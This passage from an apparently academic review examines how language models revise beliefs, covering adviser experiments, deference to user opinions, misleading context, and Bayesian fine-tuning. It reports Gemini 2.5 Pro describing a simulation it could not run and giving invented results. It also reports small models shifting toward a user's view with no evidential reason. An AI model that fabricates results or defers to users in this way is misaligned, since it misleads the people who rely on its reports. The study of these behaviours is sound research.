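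Agents can also waste effort when their beliefs are accurate. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), models correctly called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time but often kept querying it. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7% of the time when they continued. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) calls an agent overconfident if it answers on poor evidence and overcautious if it holds back on good evidence. Either behaviour could come from a bad prior or from a failure to act on a good one.

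### Errors that cancel

A bad prior and a bad update can produce a correct posterior if their errors cancel. Suppose the contrary evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, but the model that starts from 99% treats it as about 250 times as likely. That model ends at 29%, the correct posterior. A model that starts from 55% also reaches 29% if it treats the same evidence as only about three times as likely.

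Models can update too much or too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models infer more from new data than a rational agent would, which could hide an overconfident prior when the data contradict it. The base models tested by Imran and colleagues moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied, which could hide an underconfident prior. Neither result shows that the error in the prior and the error in updating cancel in any particular model.

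Further evidence can reveal the problem. Suppose the next result is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The correct probability returns to 80%, but the overreacting model goes back to 99%. If the first result had supported the claim, the errors would have added up rather than cancelling, and the model would have reached 99.996% instead of the correct 98%. A researcher who tests a model only with evidence against its prior could miss both errors.

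Luck can also hide errors. A model that puts all its probability on one hypothesis after a single experiment will sometimes be right and score better than an ideal Bayesian agent. Over many runs it will score worse, because it will sometimes rule out the true hypothesis.

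## Experiments on how models revise a starting belief

To see how far a belief moves, a researcher has to measure it before and after presenting new evidence. With people, the first measurement interferes with the second because they remember what they said. A language model has access to its first answer only if the prompt includes it, so a researcher can record that answer and then leave it out of the prompt for the second measurement.

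Kumaran and colleagues designed an experiment around this difference. In the first turn, Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers used its temperature-scaled confidence in its choice as the prior. In the second turn, they repeated the exchange and either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced that answer with "xx". They also told Gemma about an adviser, another language model trained on the same dataset, and stated how often the adviser was right, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10. The adviser agreed with Gemma's first answer, chose the other option, or had its answer replaced with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 conditions.

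The researchers tracked Gemma's confidence in its first option, even when it switched to the other one. They compared this with an ideal observer who starts from the same prior p and applies Bayes' rule to the adviser's stated accuracy a. When the adviser disagrees, the ideal odds that the first answer is right are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{a}$$

"Overconfident" here means more confident than this observer, not more confident than the facts justify. The adviser was fictitious, and its answers depended on the experimental condition rather than the true latitude.

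### The effect of seeing its own answer

Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see its first answer and the adviser agreed or gave no answer. The table shows the average final confidence of Gemma and two other models, minus the ideal observer's.

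| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| None | Shown | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Shown | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Without advice, the second prompt contains no new information about the city's latitude, so the model's confidence should not change. Gemma 3 12B's confidence did not change when its first answer was hidden, but it rose 21 points above the ideal when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer should not have mattered, because the same model had produced it from the same question and it contained no new information about the city.

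Kumaran and colleagues tested three explanations. To test whether Gemma simply copied the visible answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it an answer presented as its own. Gemma changed the answer 75% of the time when it was wrong and 9% of the time when it was right, so its response still depended on the question. They also tested whether text in the prompt outweighs knowledge from training, by putting all the relevant knowledge in the prompt as a list of 400 invented cities with their latitudes. The effect was about as large, which counts against this explanation.

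The evidence supported the third explanation, that the answer's source matters. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma changed the answer 33% of the time when it was shown and 31% when it was hidden. A Bayesian would instead give more weight to another model's answer, which is at least a little evidence, than to its own earlier answer, which adds none.

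OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, also changed its answer less often when it was shown that answer (18% of the time) than when the answer was hidden (43%). The researchers couldn't measure the model's confidence because they had no access to its token probabilities.

### How heavily models weigh disagreement

With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched 85% of the time when the adviser disagreed. Its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, compared with 3.40 times for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 times for GPT-4o. For example, someone who is 90% confident and hears a 70%-accurate adviser disagree should fall to 79%, but a fall 2.58 times as large would leave them at 63%. When the adviser agreed, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved 1.1 times as far as the ideal observer's.

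Gemma's initial confidence strongly predicted whether it would switch, but the relationship was closer to a cliff than a slope. Below a certain confidence it nearly always gave in, and above that level it mostly held firm. The ideal observer switches when the adviser is more likely to be right than they are, so their threshold equals the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's thresholds were much higher. At the threshold the two options are equally probable after the advice, so the prior odds there show what likelihood ratio Gemma in effect gave the disagreement:

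| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma's threshold | Ideal threshold | Likelihood ratio Gemma applied | Correct likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% | 3.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 92% | 60% | about 12 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 96% | 70% | about 24 | 2.3 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice does no better than chance. When such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still usually abandoned answers in which it had less than 77% confidence. The second prompt also told Gemma that it could change its answer, and Gemma may have treated this offer and the disagreement together as a hint, regardless of the adviser's accuracy. But accuracy also had an effect, since the threshold rose with it.

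Gemma 3 12B was much less affected when it could see its own answer. It then switched 39% of the time when the adviser disagreed, and its final confidence was slightly above the ideal because the boost from the visible answer roughly cancelled the overreaction. With that boost subtracted, the disagreement still carried twice the weight it should have. Seeing its own answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which switched 84% of the time with the answer visible and 88% with it hidden. In an ordinary chat the first answer stays visible, so these two models would behave quite differently when a user passes on a second opinion.

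Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models defer to opposing views, though they didn't test base models. They also argue that simple deference can't explain the results, because it should make models overweight agreement too.

### How far the ideal observer can be trusted

Kumaran and colleagues measured the overreaction after temperature scaling had removed most of the overconfidence from the priors. A starting confidence of 77% after this correction corresponds to about 98% in the network's raw output. The overreaction is therefore more than compensation for an overconfident start.

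The scaling was fitted to first-turn answers and then applied to the second turn, where it may not be accurate. This seems harmless for Gemma 3 12B, whose average confidence matched its accuracy when it received no advice and its first answer was hidden. In the same condition, GPT-4o's confidence was already 15 points too low. About half of its 31-point shortfall after the adviser disagreed may therefore have nothing to do with the adviser.

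The ideal observer also treats the adviser's errors as independent of Gemma's, although according to the prompt both models had learned from the same data. Models with the same training data probably share some mistakes. Suppose Gemma is right 90% of the time, the adviser is right 70% of the time, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.2. When they disagree, Gemma's answer is right 86% of the time, compared with 79% if their errors were independent. When they agree, it is right 92% of the time instead of 95%. For confident answers, allowing for shared errors therefore makes Gemma's overreaction to disagreement look worse and its response to agreement look slightly too strong. When the adviser is more accurate than Gemma, shared errors have the opposite effect on disagreement, so it should move Gemma further.

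### Opinions from the user

People often include their own view when they ask a model a question. Atwell and colleagues tried to separate how much a model shifts because it treats an opinion as evidence from any further shift because the opinion is the user's. They asked six models how likely it was that a negotiation would end a certain way, that an action was immoral, or that people in a certain country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each prompt contained a piece of evidence. One version gave no opinion, another said that a named person believed in the outcome, and a third said "I believe" instead. The table shows the resulting changes in log-odds, and its last column shows how far the total shift would move a probability of 50%.

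| | Another person's opinion | Extra shift if it is the user's | Total | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | +0.64 | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | +0.55 | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | +0.40 | 60% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.29 | 57% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.15 | 54% |

The two small Llama models did not shift toward a stranger's opinion but did shift toward the user's. GPT-4o mini shifted about as much in total as some of the other models, but mostly in response to someone holding the view, whether or not that person was the user. The published parts of the shift don't always add up to the published total.

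It can be rational for a model to shift its belief more for the user than for a randomly named stranger, since the user may know more about the case. But the prompts gave no reason to think the user did, and it is hard to see why the user's word should triple the odds when a stranger's leaves them unchanged.

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether user opinions bring a model closer to the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Opinions increased the error when the model's posterior was already too high and reduced it in most cases where the posterior was too low. The increase follows from the definitions, because raising a posterior that is already too high moves it further from the target. The target doesn't take the opinion into account, so this score counts any response to an opinion as a departure from Bayes' rule, even though the researchers accept that opinions can be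 evidence.

Their attempt to repair the models bears more directly on priors. They used known outcomes to calibrate each model's prior, and found that this alone made its updates less consistent with Bayes' rule. The error fell when they also rescaled the posterior by the same factor:

$$\text{new posterior odds} = \text{old posterior odds} \times \frac{\text{calibrated prior odds}}{\text{old prior odds}}$$

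Suppose a model starts at 90%, sees evidence that it assigns a likelihood ratio of 2, and reports 97.3%. Bayes' rule would have taken it to 94.7%, so its posterior odds are twice what they should be. If calibration then lowers the prior to 70%, the implied posterior falls to 82%, and the reported 97.3% is much further above it than before. Rescaling the reported posterior lowers it to 90%.

Its odds are still exactly twice what they should be. Rescaling multiplies the reported and implied odds by the same number, so it can't bring them closer in log-odds. Atwell and colleagues measured the improvement in squared differences between probabilities, which depend on where the probabilities lie. For example, doubling the odds adds 17 percentage points at 50% but only 5 at 90%. The calibrated priors were better, but the models used evidence the same way as before.

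Two kinds of training reduced the inconsistency. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 of its own answers that agreed best with Bayes' rule, and separately trained it to prefer the more consistent of two answers. Fine-tuning cut the extra shift for the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12, and preference training cut it to 0.41. But the fine-tuned model now shifted by 0.66 for a stranger's opinion, which the model had ignored before. When the researchers averaged five sampled answers instead of taking one, the fine-tuned model's total response to the user was larger than before fine-tuning.

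### Whether a confident prior resists

The thresholds in the latitude experiment suggest that a model with a strong prior should keep its answer, and *ClashEval* likewise found that models adopted a document's value less often when their own first answer had a high probability. But *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which defined confidence more strictly, found that misleading material in the prompt could change even consistent answers. On 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all of 30 samples, adding such material lowered its accuracy from 100% to 34%.

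Perfect agreement among samples can come from a wide range of priors. In their main tests, Xu and colleagues drew the samples at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates agreement. If a model gives the right answer a token probability of 90% and a single wrong one 10%, at that temperature it writes the right answer 96% of the time and would give 30 right answers in a row more than a quarter of the time. Some of the 995 priors may therefore have been much weaker than they looked. The result shows that full agreement doesn't guarantee resistance. Confidence could still help predict resistance, because selecting for full agreement removed any variation in measured confidence.

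Xu and colleagues propose looking at related facts. A model that knows who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012 may know the rest of that mathematician's career, or it may have memorised one isolated sentence. For each target question they wrote about eight questions on neighbouring facts and combined the results into a score:

$$S = \hat{p}_{\text{target}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

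Each p̂ is the share of samples with the right answer. The comparison is between the questions with the highest and lowest scores among those on which the model's first answers all agreed. In one kind of test, other agents in the conversation gave a wrong answer or discussed a plausible wrong candidate. The table shows how much accuracy fell, in percent.

| | Top 35% by score | Bottom 35% by score |
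|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 11 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16 | 26 |
| Qwen3-30B | 18 | 29 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 19 | 28 |

These drops are much smaller than the one in the first test, so the amount and kind of misleading material clearly matter. But the score predicted resistance in all four models. In the terms used for coins, agreement among samples shows where a prior is centred but reveals little about its strength, while knowledge of neighbouring facts seems to give some indication of strength. A practical drawback is that computing the score also requires an answer key for the neighbouring questions.

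Not every change of answer in these tests was a mistake, though Xu and colleagues count them all as failures. Someone who is 95% sure may well be right to reconsider when several people independently contradict them. Stronger evidence of failure comes from cases where the other agents stated only true facts about the wrong candidate and never addressed the question. Those facts are not evidence about the answer, yet accuracy on the low-scoring questions kept falling as the agents added more of them.

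Reasoning before the answer had mixed effects. With misleading documents, it increased the drop in accuracy on Qwen3-30B's high-scoring questions from 15% to 34%. Asking the model to reconsider in a second turn worked better, reducing the drop in nearly every test.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it had not known, rewarding it for giving the same answer whatever text surrounded the question. It then got 61% right under misleading pressure, compared with 31% and 33% for two ordinary ways of teaching facts. This training strengthens a prior whether or not its centre is right. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use it to make a false belief resistant to correction.

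### Adding up votes before and after the evidence

If a model tends to drop its prior when evidence arrives, a researcher can carry the prior forward for it. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, do this in a system that searches datasets for surprising results. Language models propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and report the outcome. GPT-4o says whether the hypothesis is true 30 times before seeing the outcome and 30 times after. With k₀ "true" votes before and k₁ after, out of n each time, the two beliefs are

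$$\text{prior: } \text{Beta}(1+k_0,\; 1+n-k_0), \qquad \text{posterior: } \text{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\; 1+2n-k_0-k_1)$$

Suppose GPT-4o votes "true" all 30 times at first, then is given results that fit both sides equally well and splits 15 to 15. Such evidence should leave the belief at its prior mean of 97%. The second set of votes alone gives 50%, with no weight on the prior. The formula includes both sets and gives 46/62, or 74%, so keeping the first votes recovers about half of the drop from 97% to 50%.

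When the model does carry its own prior forward, the formula has the opposite fault and counts that prior twice. If the results are uninformative and GPT-4o votes "true" 24 times out of 30 both before and after seeing them, the mean hardly moves, but the strength of the belief rises from 32 to 62. The initial strength is also arbitrary, because it depends on the number of votes. OpenAI's o4-mini voted only 8 times, so its priors had a strength of 10 however confident it was.

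This affects which results the system labels surprising, because a result qualifies only if the mean belief reaches or crosses 50%. If 24 of 30 first-round votes are "true", the mean falls to 50% or below only when 6 or fewer second-round votes are "true". If the second round were counted alone, 15 or fewer would be enough. A system built this way will miss many cases in which the evidence weakened a confident prior without reversing it.

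Comparing the model's beliefs before and after still identified surprising results far better than asking the model directly. Agarwal and colleagues had people with postgraduate degrees in technical subjects judge the findings. The judges were surprised by 67% of the results found with the before-and-after method, compared with 11% when the search relied on GPT-4o saying that a result was surprising. More of the surprises changed GPT-4o's belief from true to false than from false to true. These results can't be used to measure calibration or show that GPT-4o believes hypotheses too readily, because the system deliberately looks for hypotheses on which GPT-4o changes its mind.

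### When researchers supply the prior

All these experiments leave the model to judge how good the evidence is. *From Prompts to Posteriors* removes that difficulty with ProteinWorld, a game of identifying invented protein classes. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of each class's attributes, and a description of what each experiment measures, so the model only needs to calculate.

In one example with four classes and equal priors, an experiment returned a value of −1.4657. That value is about 29 times as probable for a class called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and practically impossible for the other two. The correct posterior is therefore 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36%. It ranked the classes correctly but treated a likelihood ratio of 29 as if it were 1.8. With reasoning, it wrote out each density and got the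 exact answer.

Other reasoning models came similarly close, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off by the length limit. They also often wasted thousands of tokens checking a result that was already correct.

In a harder version, the likelihood has no formula because of how the attributes depend on one another, so the practical way to estimate it is to simulate many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's posteriors after two experiments, again starting from equal priors.

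| Class | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 10% | 55% | 37% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 1% | 45% | 21% |
| Luminase | 16% | 4% | 0% | 15% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 85% | 0% | 27% |

When Gemini could only reason, it described running the simulation it needed, which it had no way to run, and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it replaced each distribution with its average and permanently ruled out two classes that together should have received 42% of the probability. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation and almost matched the reference.

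The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions with 40 animals. No prompt can list the likelihoods for every animal and question, so here they compared each model's posterior with one calculated from the model's own likelihoods. Without reasoning, some of the weaker models ended up assigning almost no probability to the right animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

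These results show that reasoning models, at least, can apply Bayes' rule when given the numbers, which removes one explanation for bad posteriors. They don't show whether the models would supply good numbers themselves. If the available information justifies equal odds between two classes but a model gives one of them a prior of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 29 in favor of that class raises its probability to 23% instead of 97%, even if the model calculates correctly. Even in Twenty Questions, where the prior was uniform over the candidates, the model drew up the list of candidates, so any animal it failed to think of had a prior of zero unless a later revision of the list added it.

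### Training models to update

Developers can also train a model to update its beliefs well without writing out a calculation. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, examined models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then told which one the traveller preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller's taste stays the same throughout, so each choice is evidence about it.

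An ideal Bayesian assistant keeps a probability for every possible set of a traveller's tastes and recommends the flight with the highest expected value. Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B to imitate this assistant, including its early mistakes, and another to name the flight the traveller chose. On new travellers, the copy trained to imitate the assistant agreed with it 84% of the time, and the other copy agreed 69% of the time. Without this training, the model was close to the one in three expected from guessing.

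Imitating a fallible teacher probably works better than learning from the right answers because the evidence in the early rounds is too limited to determine the right answer, which makes it a very noisy training signal. The assistant's recommendation depends only on information the model can also see. However, the comparison favours the imitator because it measures agreement with the assistant that the imitator learned to copy.

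The imitator's mistakes were also more sensible. When it departed from the assistant's recommendation, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the copy trained on right answers. Both models were more decisive than the assistant and put too much probability on the flight they recommended.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then used linear probes to look inside the networks for the assistant's beliefs about the traveller. They could read these beliefs from the middle layers of both trained models, and more accurately in the imitator. When they changed the imitator's internal activity to insert a particular prior about the traveller's tastes, its recommendations partly changed to match. Transplanting the imitator's beliefs into the other model brought that model closer to the assistant, but not as close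 as the imitator, so the imitator had also learned to turn beliefs into recommendations better.

According to Atwell and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues found that the benefits of such training seem to extend to other tasks. Presumably, the habit of updating carries over. The assistant also starts every series with a prior about what travellers like, and bases its first-round recommendations entirely on that prior. A model that learns to imitate the assistant will learn the prior too, whether or not it fits the travellers the model later makes recommendations to.
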